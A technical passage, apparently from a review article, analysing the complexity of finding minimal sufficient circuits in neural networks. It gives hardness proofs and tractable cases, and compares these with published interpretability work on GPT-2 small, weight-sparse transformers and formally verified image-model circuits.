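Circuit queries allow the same kind of merging, although Adolfi and colleagues do not consider it. Suppose a network has L layers of at most w neurons, the query lists m inputs, and every activation in every circuit fits into b bits. The later layers depend on the earlier ones only through the activations of the layer in between. Across the m inputs, that layer has at most wm activations, which can take at most 2^(bwm) combinations of values. If two partial circuits produce the same combination, an algorithm can discard the larger one.

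For each combination that can occur at a layer, the algorithm records the fewest neurons that produce it. It then tries every subset of the next layer with every recorded combination, computes the new activations, and keeps the smallest count for each result. After the last layer, it picks the cheapest combination that gives the right output on all m inputs and traces the choices back. This takes about

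L · 2^(bwm) · 2^w

updates, each in polynomial time. **The local sufficient circuit query is therefore fixed-parameter tractable relative to width, bits per activation and number of inputs together, at any depth.**

A small example network has one input neuron, with x = 1, and three hidden layers, each with two neurons, p and q. Each hidden neuron computes its output from the layer before it.

| Hidden layer | p | q | Whole network |
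|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x | (1, 1) |
| 2 | max(0, p + q) | max(0, p − q) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | max(0, p + q − 1) | max(0, q) | (1, 0) |

The output neuron adds the last p and q with a bias of −½, so the network outputs 1. The next table lists the pairs (p, q) that some circuit can produce, each followed by the fewest hidden neurons needed.

| After hidden layer | Pairs and fewest neurons |
|---|---|
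| 1 | (0, 0): 0, (1, 0): 1, (0, 1): 1, (1, 1): 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0): 0, (1, 0): 2, (0, 1): 2, (1, 1): 3, (2, 0): 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0): 0, (0, 1): 3, (1, 0): 4, (1, 1): 5 |

The pair that switches the output on with the fewest hidden neurons is (0, 1), which needs three. Tracing back gives p in the first layer and q in the second and third. In the whole network, those two q neurons output 0 because the signals from p and q in the first layer cancel. They become active only when the circuit leaves out the first-layer q. An analyst who discarded inactive neurons at the start would therefore miss this circuit. Greedy deletion also misses it if it removes the two inactive neurons first, and stops at a circuit of four hidden neurons.

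Three hidden layers give only 64 circuits, so the saving is slight. Ten such layers give 4¹⁰, or about a million, but if all activations lie between 0 and 3, the algorithm needs at most 16 × 4 = 64 updates per layer, or 640 in total.

A similar table solves ablation and clamping, with the number of deleted or clamped neurons in place of the number kept. The algorithm also solves the global sufficient circuit query when its list contains every possible input. A network of width w has at most w input neurons, so there are at most 2^w inputs of 0s and 1s. The exponent then contains b·w·2^w, which is already 48 for w = 3 and b = 2.

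The running time rises steeply with width.

| Width | Bits per activation | Inputs | Updates per layer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 64 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 10¹² |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 2 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 10⁶⁰² |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 10²⁷⁰⁹ |

A layer of 1,000 neurons is thus far too wide to be tractable, even with binary activations and a single input. The network must also be deep, because the guarantee improves on exhaustive search only if there are more than about bm + 1 hidden layers. For 8-bit activations, this means more than nine layers for one input and more than about 800 for a hundred inputs.

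### A hard network three neurons wide

Without a limit on precision, the number of combinations can double with every layer. Suppose each layer i has a neuron that adds 2^i to a running total if the circuit includes it. Every selection of these neurons then gives a different total, so the algorithm can never merge two partial circuits.

No other algorithm avoids the problem in general, unless P = NP. The proof, which Adolfi and colleagues do not give, is a reduction from a version of the subset sum problem: given n positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, choose exactly k of them with sum T. Let K be the largest of the numbers, and let D be a whole number above nK. The network has n hidden layers, each with three neurons:

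- A choice neuron always outputs 1. In layer i, it stands for the number aᵢ.
- A running total A starts at D and grows by aᵢ if the circuit keeps the choice neuron of layer i.
- A running total B starts at D and grows by K − aᵢ if the circuit keeps that choice neuron.

The input neuron, with x = 1, gives both totals their starting value D. One output neuron checks that A is at least D + T, and the other checks that B is at least D + kK − T. A program can first reject the instances where the whole network fails either check or T is above kK, because they have no solution. In the remaining instances, the whole network passes both checks. The requested size is 2n + k + 3, enough for the input and output neurons, all the running totals and k choice neurons.

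A circuit cannot save neurons by dropping part of a running total. The total would lose D, and all later additions together come to less than D. The circuit therefore keeps at most k choice neurons. Suppose it keeps j of them, and that their numbers have sum s. The two checks require

s ≥ T and jK − s ≥ kK − T.

Adding these gives jK ≥ kK, so j = k. The second check then becomes s ≤ T, so s = T. Conversely, any k numbers that sum to T give a sufficient circuit.

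For the numbers 2, 3 and 7 with k = 2 and T = 9, K is 7 and D can be 22.

| Numbers kept | A (at least 31) | B (at least 27) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 7 (whole network) | 34 | 31 | 1, 1 |
| 2 and 7 | 31 | 27 | 1, 1 |
| 3 and 7 | 32 | 26 | 1, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 27 | 31 | 0, 1 |

Only 2 and 7 reproduce the outputs of the whole network. A program could easily satisfy a single check by keeping the k choice neurons that add the most to that total. The two checks conflict because a large number helps A and a small one helps B.

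On the input x = 0, both totals start at 0 and stay below their thresholds, so the network and all its circuits output 0. The global query therefore has the same solutions. **The sufficient circuit query is NP-hard on networks three neurons wide, in both its local and its global form.** Relative to width alone it is para-NP-hard. (If the definition requires every neuron in a circuit to have an incoming connection, a fourth neuron per layer can relay the input to the choice neurons and to an output neuron of its own.)

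Limiting the largest weight and bias does not help, because dividing D, the numbers and the thresholds by 2D keeps all weights and biases at 1 or below without changing the outputs. The difficulty then comes from the digits after the decimal point.

This result and one more observation settle the 2,048 parameter combinations that the published theorems leave open, all of which include the given network's width w. The observation is that circuit discovery is tractable when both the width and the requested circuit size u are small. If the network has at most u layers, it has at most uw neurons, and exhaustive search is enough. In a deeper network, any circuit of at most u neurons leaves some layer empty, and no signal can cross an empty layer. Only neurons after the last empty layer affect the output, and they all lie in the last u layers, so there are at most 2^(uw) cases to try.

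A small depth for the requested circuit has the same effect, since depth times width limits its size. Of the 2,048 combinations, 1,536 include the size or the depth of the requested circuit and are tractable. The remaining 512 are hard, because the three-neuron network keeps every quantity in them constant. In total, 11,776 of the 16,383 combinations are tractable and 4,607 are hard.

The tractable cases with a small requested circuit size are of little practical value, because a circuit in a plain multi-layer perceptron needs at least one neuron in every layer for its output to depend on the input. Transformers are different, because their residual connections carry signals past a layer.

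The hardness proof needs numbers whose length grows with the size of the problem, while real networks store each weight in a fixed number of bits. So width is a more serious obstacle than precision for trained networks.

### Treewidth and rank-width

A network can be wide and still have a simple structure, for example if its connections form a tree. Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. A tree decomposition puts the vertices into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. The two endpoints of each edge must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width possible.

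A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph whose n vertices are all joined to each other has treewidth n − 1. A network of width w has treewidth at most 2w − 1, because each pair of consecutive layers can form a bag. An algorithm can process the bags one at a time and store only the state of the current bag, much as the algorithm for narrow networks stores only the state of one layer.

Rank-width is also small for some dense graphs. It is defined using a tree whose leaves are the graph's vertices and whose inner nodes each have three neighbours. Cutting an edge of this tree splits the vertices into two groups, and a table of 0s and 1s shows which vertices in one group are joined to which in the other. The rank of this table is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent in arithmetic modulo 2. The width of the tree is the largest rank over all cuts, and the rank-width of the graph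 is the smallest width of any such tree. If all vertices are joined to each other, every row is the same and the rank-width is 1. A graph of treewidth t has rank-width at most 3 · 2^(t−1), as Ordyniak and colleagues note, but a small rank-width does not imply a small treewidth.

Ordyniak and colleagues study how to explain the decisions of Boolean circuits with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. They consider the smallest sets of input features that guarantee a result and the smallest that change or exclude it, both for a single input and for all inputs. These four problems are fixed-parameter tractable relative to rank-width if the number of majority gates is constant.

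The proof expresses each problem as a formula in monadic second-order logic, in which variables can stand for sets of gates. One part of the formula states that a set A contains exactly the gates that output 1. An AND gate belongs to A if and only if all the gates that feed it do, an OR gate if and only if at least one does, and a NOT gate if and only if the gate that feeds it does not. The rest of the formula states that a set S of features fixes the output. A general theorem by Bergougnoux and colleagues provides an algorithm that finds the smallest such S in fixed-parameter time, with the rank-width and the length of the formula as parameters. Each majority gate adds its own part to the formula, so the number of majority gates must stay constant.

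This theorem covers several kinds of model. A decision tree with ℓ leaves of the rarer class becomes a Boolean circuit of rank-width at most 3 · 2^ℓ, which is 96 for five leaves. The 2024 version of the paper also covers ordered binary decision diagrams, which test the features in a fixed order. For a group of diagrams that share an order, Ordyniak and colleagues obtain fixed-parameter tractability with the number of diagrams and their width as a combined parameter.

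### From Boolean circuits to neural networks

The logical method can also answer circuit queries about Boolean circuits, although Ordyniak and colleagues do not use it for this. Here S is the set of gates that the circuit keeps. A gate belongs to A if and only if it belongs to S and its usual rule gives 1, so deleted gates output 0. The formula requires the right output on the given input, and the theorem's algorithm finds the smallest S. For the global query, the formula requires the reduced circuit to agree with the whole one on every input. Both formulas have constant length, so both queries are fixed-parameter tractable relative to rank-width, again provided that the number of majority gates is constant.

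Neural networks do not meet these conditions. A neuron computes a weighted sum, which takes many AND, OR and NOT gates to express. Representing each neuron by a majority gate instead would make the number of majority gates grow with the size of the network.

Fully connected layers also have a large treewidth. Suppose two consecutive layers have w neurons each. If two neurons in one layer share no bag, and two neurons in the other layer share none either, these four neurons form a cycle of four edges in which opposite neurons share no bag. No tree decomposition allows this, so in at least one layer, every two neurons share a bag. The bags that contain a given neuron form a subtree, and if every two of these subtrees overlap, they all have a bag in common. One bag therefore contains an entire layer, so the treewidth is at least w − 1.

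The same network has rank-width at most 2, because every neuron in a layer has the same neighbours. This doesn't help, since the theorem accounts only for which neurons are connected, while the output also depends on the weights.

Extending the logical method to neural networks would require translating each neuron into logic gates without making the treewidth much larger. Precision must be limited, because the problem is still hard for the three-neuron network, which has treewidth at most 5. If activations and partial sums fit into b bits, small groups of gates could add up the incoming signals one at a time, in an order that follows the tree decomposition. The formula would also need a label for each neuron, so that deleting the neuron turns off all of its gates at once.

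If the treewidth of the resulting logic circuit depended only on b and the network's treewidth, both the local and the global query would be fixed-parameter tractable in these two parameters. This would cover networks that are wide but tree-like, which the layer-by-layer algorithm cannot handle. Such general theorems usually guarantee only running times that grow extremely fast with the parameter, so a usable program would more likely process the bags directly.

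A sparse network is not necessarily tree-like. A square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 vertices has a treewidth of 1,000, although no vertex has more than four neighbours. In the clique network, each edge neuron receives signals from only two vertex neurons, yet the query is still hard. Training can produce transformers in which most weights are zero, but the number of remaining connections does not determine their treewidth.

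## Parameter values in published circuit analyses

Language models are shallow but wide. GPT-2 small, the subject of many circuit analyses, has only 12 layers, but a small depth does not make the sufficient circuit query tractable unless the width is also small. Whether an exact search is feasible therefore depends mostly on the unit of analysis. GPT-2 small has 24 units if an analyst counts each layer's attention part and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) as one unit each, but more than 32,000 if the analyst counts the connections between attention heads and MLPs.

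### A circuit of 26 attention heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer, and the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* for predicting the right name consists of 26 of them. The prompts come from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 such prompts, the whole model gives the correct name a higher probability than the incorrect one 99.3 per cent of the time.

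The paper found these heads by tracing effects backwards from the output, a method that does not guarantee the smallest circuit. An exact search would have to run many circuits. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, and a run takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A 16-token prompt takes about 4 billion operations. Hardware that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second can run about 25,000 such prompts per second.

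| Search | Circuits to run | Time for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All subsets of the 144 heads | 2.2 × 10⁴³ | 3 × 10³¹ years |
| All sets of exactly 26 heads | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| All subsets of 20 chosen heads | 1,048,576 | 42 seconds |

Fixing the circuit size at 26 reduces the work by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵, but the search is still infeasible. If the search is limited to 20 candidate heads and the other 124 are left as they are, it takes only 70 minutes, even with a hundred prompts.

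The published circuit could be used as the candidate set. Running all 2²⁶ (about 67 million) subsets of its 26 heads would take 45 minutes per prompt and would show whether a smaller circuit within it does equally well. The same runs would also complete the paper's test for superfluous heads, because they cover all of the roughly 34 million sets of other heads that the test could remove before each head. The search would not cover circuits that use any of the other 118 heads.

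### Positions and connections as units

Dividing a model into finer units makes the search larger even when the circuit has the same size. *Interpretability in the Wild* treats each head at each token position as a separate node, and its 26 heads amount to 1.1 per cent of all head-position pairs. This implies about 2,400 pairs and about 10⁶¹ ways to choose 26 of them.

ACDC, a 2023 algorithm, prunes the connections between a model's components, called edges. Each attention head has three inputs: a query and a key, which determine which positions it attends to, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. Each input can receive signals from the token embedding and from every head and MLP in earlier layers. GPT-2 small therefore has 32,491 edges, with 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. Conmy and colleagues reported that ACDC kept 68 edges for a task in which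 the model must complete a date with a later year. There are about 2 × 10²¹⁰ ways to choose 68 of the 32,491 edges.

Larger models have more edges. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 in Gemma-2-2b, which has two billion parameters. Sun cites the hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues as a reason not to search for an exact circuit, and instead scores each edge by the change in performance when that edge alone is ablated. Where the analysis needs a definite circuit, Sun takes the 200 highest-scoring components.

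*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of a model's edges. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. In Gemma-2-2b, 0.1 per cent would be about 79 edges by Sun's count.

The benchmark compares circuits made of different units by their weighted edge count. A component counts as all its outgoing edges, and a quarter of its neurons count as a quarter of those edges. Circuits made of whole components do poorly by this measure, probably because each component adds many edges at once, as Mueller and colleagues explain.

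### What coarse units leave out

If the units are the 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, exhaustive search takes about 11 minutes per prompt. The result would show which layers matter, but not what happens inside them.

Describing a circuit by its heads gives more detail but still omits much of the computation. *Interpretability in the Wild* leaves the MLPs in place and does not analyse them. Removing any single MLP except the first has little effect on task performance, but removing all the later ones together makes the model fail. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs that the circuit does not list.

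The smallest circuit also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose one head can perform a task using all 16 of its internal channels, while two other heads can perform it together using one channel each. The first solution is smaller when counted in heads (one versus two), but the second is smaller when counted in channels (two versus 16). Finding the smallest circuit of heads therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit of neurons.

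Adolfi and colleagues choose neurons as units because they consider neurons closer to the computations a network performs. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to correspond to a single concept.

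Features make circuits easier to read but enlarge the search. With 10,000 features at each of two points in a model, there are 100 million possible edges between them. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that methods that learn which edges to keep need one adjustable parameter for each possible edge. Their own method, CircuitLasso, predicts later features from earlier ones by linear regression, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. It ran on models of up to nine billion parameters. The computation it needs still grows with the square of the number of features, and its edges are statistical dependencies. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not optimise for faithfulness, so the circuit it finds may not be sufficient.

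Attribution graphs also connect learned features, but usually for one prompt at a time. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, say this method has found circuits for various behaviours in production models. They also say that it does not fully explain attention patterns, and that the connections between features are too noisy to give clean circuits across many prompts. Analysing a single prompt minimises the number of inputs, but the number of features remains very large.

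### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the search method. They trained transformers on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels in the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

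A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a single channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that keeps the error below a target. They used gradient descent on batches of 128 sequences to select which nodes to keep, and fixed each removed node's activation at its average over the training data. To tune this procedure, they ran 256 pruning jobs for every combination of model and task.

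At the same target error, the circuits in sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of comparable overall quality. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type. Across the tasks, removing a circuit's nodes from the whole model severely impairs performance.

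The pruning used by Gao and colleagues does not prove that their circuits are minimal, although they call them that. It left nodes with negligible effect, which they removed by hand in the three tasks they studied closely. The string circuit has only 12 nodes, so it could serve as a candidate set for an exhaustive search. Running all 4,096 of its subsets on 128 sequences would take about half a million runs and would show whether it contains a smaller circuit.

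Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to describe single weights. In sparse models, its automated procedure finds a description that holds on new text for up to 20 to 30 per cent of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the model's error, compared with 0 to 3 per cent in dense models.

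A small circuit of fine units can be harder to find than a larger circuit of coarse ones. A model with eight layers and 2,048 channels has 65,536 nodes from the reads and writes of the residual stream alone. The table shows how many sets of the right size an exhaustive search would have to check.

| Unit | Model | Units | Circuit size | Sets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | GPT-2 small | 144 | 26 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
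| Head at one token position | GPT-2 small | About 2,400 | 26 | 10⁶¹ |
| Edge between components | GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 68 | 2 × 10²¹⁰ |
| Edge between components | Gemma-2-2b | More than 79,000 | 79 (0.1%) | 10²⁷⁰ |
| Neuron or channel | Typical weight-sparse model | More than 65,000 | 12 | 10⁴⁹ |

Gao and colleagues also found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and the model more capable. The requested size therefore shrinks, but it is among the parameters that, according to the theorems, leave the query hard even when they are small. Width grows, and the guarantee for exhaustive search requires it to be small.

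### Circuits with few incoming connections

Sparsity can help by limiting the number of incoming connections per neuron, which is not one of the fourteen parameters. The following argument is not from the papers discussed here. Suppose every neuron in a multi-layer perceptron, including the output neurons, has at most d nonzero incoming weights, and the requested circuit size is s. In a smallest sufficient circuit, every hidden neuron has a path inside the circuit to an output neuron, because deleting a neuron without such a path would not change the output.

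An algorithm can therefore start at the output neurons and work backwards. Each neuron has at most d sources, and the algorithm tries every subset of them for each neuron it keeps, which gives at most 2^(ds) circuits to run. **The local sufficient circuit query is thus fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter combines the requested size and the largest number of incoming connections.** This is consistent with the clique reduction, where d grows with the number of edges because the output neuron receives signals from every edge neuron.

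Weight-sparse transformers come closer to this condition than dense ones, but they may not meet it because many nodes can write to the same residual stream channel. In the string circuit, the two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The six channels in a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 edges, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217.

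If every node had ten sources, at most about 10¹⁴ circuits of 12 nodes would lead to a given output node, by a tighter bound than 2^(ds). Testing them all at 25,000 runs per second would still take more than a century. But this is far fewer than the 10⁴⁹ sets in the table, and the number would not grow with the width of the model.

### The number of prompts

The four tasks in *MIB* range from 260 prompts for a simple multiple-choice task to about 75,000 for arithmetic. In a local exhaustive search, running time grows only linearly with the number of prompts. Testing every subset of a given set of 20 heads in GPT-2 small on 75,000 prompts would take about 36 days.

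The number of prompts matters much more for the layer-by-layer algorithm for narrow networks, because it appears in the exponent. With 2,048 channels and a single bit per activation, the bound is about 10¹²³³ updates per layer for one prompt and 10⁷⁹⁵³⁰ for 128 prompts. Both bounds would be larger if they counted the separate activations that a transformer stores for every token.

Global queries are even harder to answer. The weight-sparse models use 2,048 different tokens and read up to 256 at a time, so there are about 10⁸⁴⁸ possible inputs of full length. None of these analyses could establish global sufficiency by running every input. They also rarely require exact agreement on the inputs they test. Instead, a circuit's performance only has to be close enough to a target or to the whole model's performance.

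### Which settings are tractable

Adolfi and colleagues argue that their hardness results are relevant to neuron-level analyses of transformers, but the theorems do not prove hardness for queries about attention heads. Exhaustive search works for both neurons and attention heads. The settings fall into three groups.

| Setting | Relevant values | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen heads, or the 12 nodes of the string circuit | Candidate set of at most 20 | Parameter small, query FPT |
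| Attention and MLP parts of GPT-2 small | 24 units in total | Parameter small, query FPT |
| Small circuit of neurons in a shallow, wide network | Small depth and circuit size, large width | Parameters small, query still hard |
| All heads of GPT-2 small | 144 units in total | FPT, but parameter too large |
| Neurons or channels, searched layer by layer | Width of 2,048 | FPT, but parameters too large |

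The third row describes the usual aim of circuit discovery, which is to find a few neurons in a model with thousands per layer. Weight-sparse models would move from this row to the first group only if every node had few incoming connections. Gao and colleagues report edge counts for a few components, but not the maximum for a whole model.

### Do trained networks resemble the hard instances?

The hardness proofs need only one family of difficult networks, and training may never produce anything similar. In the clique network, every hidden neuron has the same activation, and deleting one neuron at a time may reveal nothing. Testing components individually is more informative in GPT-2 small. When *Interpretability in the Wild* replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value from a prompt with different names, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect.

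*MIB* provides broader evidence with a score that measures how far a method's circuits differ from the whole model across all ten sizes, where 0 is perfect. Randomly chosen edges score between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect separately, scores between 0.00 and 0.22. Such estimates would help little in a large clique network, so trained models seem easier in this respect.

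However, a circuit with a good score is faithful for its size but may not be the smallest faithful circuit. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how often a method ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. The best method did so 81 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for random scores and only 28 per cent for measuring the exact effect of each edge, one at a time. They suggest two reasons for this last method's uneven results: they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing several together. The hardness proofs rely on the second difficulty.

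Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a "benevolent" structure, possibly redundancy, that makes general queries easy. But they argue that the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because the known failures of heuristics such as ACDC are what one would expect if the problems were hard. They also cite theoretical work on how well any heuristic can perform on intractable problems.

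These failures are consistent with hardness but do not establish it, because a heuristic can also fail on an easy problem. In the earlier network with eight hidden neurons, for example, binary search can return a five-neuron circuit, although a program can find the smallest circuit by ranking the neurons. Adolfi and colleagues write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis "captures a lower bound on real-world complexity". Their theorems concern only the worst case, so they cannot support this claim.

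Disagreement between circuits can have other causes too. Sun compared the edge scores of Gemma-2-2b on 64 kinds of addition problem, which differ in the number of digits in each operand, and no two kinds gave identical scores. The model's accuracy also varied, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first or second. Some of the variation in scores may therefore reflect real differences in how the model handles the problems, and some may be noise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on *MIB*.

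### What redundancy changes

Redundancy makes some queries easier and others harder. Suppose a behaviour takes five steps and the network has three neurons for each step, any one of which is enough. There are then 3⁵ = 243 smallest sufficient circuits, each with five neurons, and greedy deletion finds one of them regardless of the order in which it tries the neurons. Two runs in random orders would share fewer than two neurons on average. An analyst might take this disagreement to mean the problem is hard, even though every run has found a smallest circuit.

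Ablation becomes harder in the same network. Deleting one or two neurons never stops the behaviour, and deleting three stops it only if they are all the copies for one step, which is true of five of the 455 possible sets. With ten copies for each step instead of three, the smallest successful ablation would contain ten neurons. Redundancy therefore increases the size of the set the analyst must find, which is the exponent in an exhaustive search.

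GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. Some of its heads copy the correct name to the output only after the heads that normally do so have been ablated, so testing heads one at a time in the intact model can miss them. Copies in trained networks are also rarely exact, which removes the main advantage for sufficient circuits. If one copy needs more supporting neurons than another, greedy deletion may keep that copy and stop at a circuit that is minimal but not the smallest.

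## Experiments with exact solvers and verified circuits

Solvers for satisfiability and integer programming often handle large NP-complete problems in reasonable time, although they take exponential time in the worst case. The local sufficient circuit query is NP-complete, so it can be translated into a problem for either kind of solver.

### Encoding a circuit query for a solver

An integer program asks for the smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The following translation adapts a standard encoding of ReLU networks and does not come from the papers on circuits. Each hidden neuron has two yes/no variables: s is 1 if the circuit keeps the neuron, and p is 1 if the neuron is active. Write z for the neuron's weighted sum, including the bias, a for its output, and U for a number that z never exceeds in absolute value.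 The inequalities are

- 0 ≤ a ≤ U·p
- p ≤ s
- a ≤ z + U·(1 − p)
- a ≥ z − U·(1 − s)

If s = 0, the first two lines force a to be 0, as deletion requires. If s = 1, the four lines together force a = max(0, z). A final inequality keeps the output neuron's sum on the right side of its threshold, and the solver minimises the sum of all the s variables. For the ten-neuron clique network with the triangle abc, the program has 16 yes/no variables, and its optimal solution keeps the six hidden neurons of the triangle circuit.

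Each further input needs its own copies of a, z and p, but all inputs share s. Checking a network with h hidden neurons on m inputs therefore takes h(m + 1) yes/no variables. Global queries do not fit this format well because the list of inputs would be far too long. A common remedy is to alternate between two programs. One finds a circuit that works on the inputs listed so far, and the other searches for an input on which that circuit fails and adds it to the list.

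None of the experiments discussed here solves such a program for sufficiency. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use integer programming for an easier goal. They give every edge of a language model a score that estimates its effect on the task. The solver then selects at most k edges with the highest total score, provided that every component in use has a selected edge coming in and another going out. Without this condition, a program could take the k highest-scoring edges. They ran the solver on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B, and covered only some of the benchmark's models and tasks because of the computation required.

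The solver found circuits with much higher total scores than the usual greedy selection did, but these circuits were hardly better. On validation data, their distance from the whole model shrank in three of six combinations of model and task and grew in the other three, which all used Gemma-2 2B. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores do not reflect the edges' importance. In GPT-2 small, for example, 9.1 per cent of the edges with nonzero scores scored positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others.

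A sum of scores also cannot capture cases where two edges matter only together, and such interactions make the circuit query hard. The experiment shows that a solver can handle tens of thousands of edges if it treats their effects as additive, but not that the sufficiency query is feasible at that size.

### Guarantees over regions of inputs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps the sufficiency requirement but relaxes exact agreement to a tolerance δ, and extends it from a few images to every slightly altered version of them. Let M(z) be the model's score for the correct class on image z, and C(z) the circuit's score. A circuit is input-robust if

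|C(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ

for every z in a region around the given images. The region contains every image whose pixels all differ by at most ε from those of a given image. This is more than a local guarantee, because the region contains infinitely many images, but it is still far from a global one.

Under the paper's second guarantee, a circuit is patching-robust if its score on a given image x stays within δ of M(x) when the removed units take the values they would have on any one image in the region. Using these values answers the objection that zero is an arbitrary replacement, but the guarantee is weak when the region is small. At ε = 0, the removed units would keep their normal values, so even an empty circuit would pass. The paper does not draw this conclusion, but its measurements fit it. In a digit classifier with 34 neurons, the average patching-robust circuit has 11 neurons at ε = 0.005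 and 23 at ε = 0.05.

Running the circuit on sample images cannot prove either guarantee, so the paper uses a neural network verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. To check input robustness, the method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier determines whether any input in the region makes the model's and the circuit's scores differ by more than δ. To check patching robustness, the method runs the circuit on x and the model on another image z from the region, and extra connections copy the removed units' values from the model into the circuit. To check both guarantees at once, the method uses a network with three branches.

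The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the outputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU neuron being active or inactive, and bounds each case separately. The number of cases can double with each neuron it splits on. In most of the experiments, each query has a 45-second limit, after which the answer is recorded as unknown.

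### Verified and sampled circuits compared

The experiments use four image models. TaxiNet guides an aircraft along a runway, and the other three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The units are neurons in the digit classifier and filters in the other models. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.

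Both methods use greedy deletion and replace removed units with zero. The sampling method accepts a deletion if the scores still agree on three images, while the verified method requires a proof that they agree throughout the region around those images. The table averages each method's results over at least 100 sets of three images per model. "Robust" means that the verifier could confirm the circuit's input robustness afterwards.

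| Model | Units | Sampled circuit | Robust | Time | Verified circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 units | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 units | 3 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 units | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 units | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 units | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 units | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 units | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 units | 50 min |

(One of the paper's tables gives 31 units for MNIST, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

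All the verified circuits are robust because the method accepts only deletions it can prove safe. They have at most about three more units on average than the sampled circuits, but finding them takes thousands of times longer. The low robustness of the sampled circuits shows that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement on nearby ones. How a method that also sampled altered images would compare remains unclear from this result.

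The gap also depends on what the circuit must preserve. In one variant for MNIST, the correct class only has to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. Here 73 per cent of the sampled circuits are robust, and they have 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the verified ones. When the regions are larger, few neurons can be removed. At ε = 0.05, five times the value in the table, the verified MNIST circuits keep 28.8 of the 34 neurons and take 28 minutes to find.

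For patching robustness, the paper compares verified circuits with circuits found by replacing removed units with zero or with their average activation. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found by replacement are robust, depending on the model and the replacement. On CIFAR-10, the verified method takes 90 minutes and keeps 65.6 of the 72 filters. The verifier timed out on 31 per cent of the CIFAR-10 checks, and the paper leaves these cases out of the robustness percentages.

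The number of units is the small quantity in all four models. TaxiNet has eight filters, so it has only 256 possible circuits. Verifying all of them would find the smallest one that passes, and would take about an hour and a half at the greedy search's average of about 22 seconds per check. The MNIST network has 1.7 × 10¹⁰ circuits. Running each on three images would take less than a minute at a billion runs per second, but verifying each at 18 seconds would take nearly 10,000 years.

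Verification therefore takes most of the computing time, and having few units does not limit how long a single check can take. Likewise, the global robustness query is coNP-hard even with a single candidate neuron. The experiments show that verified discovery is feasible for these models and regions, but do not establish a tractable case. For larger models, the paper relies on faster verifiers.

### Minimality and blocking sets

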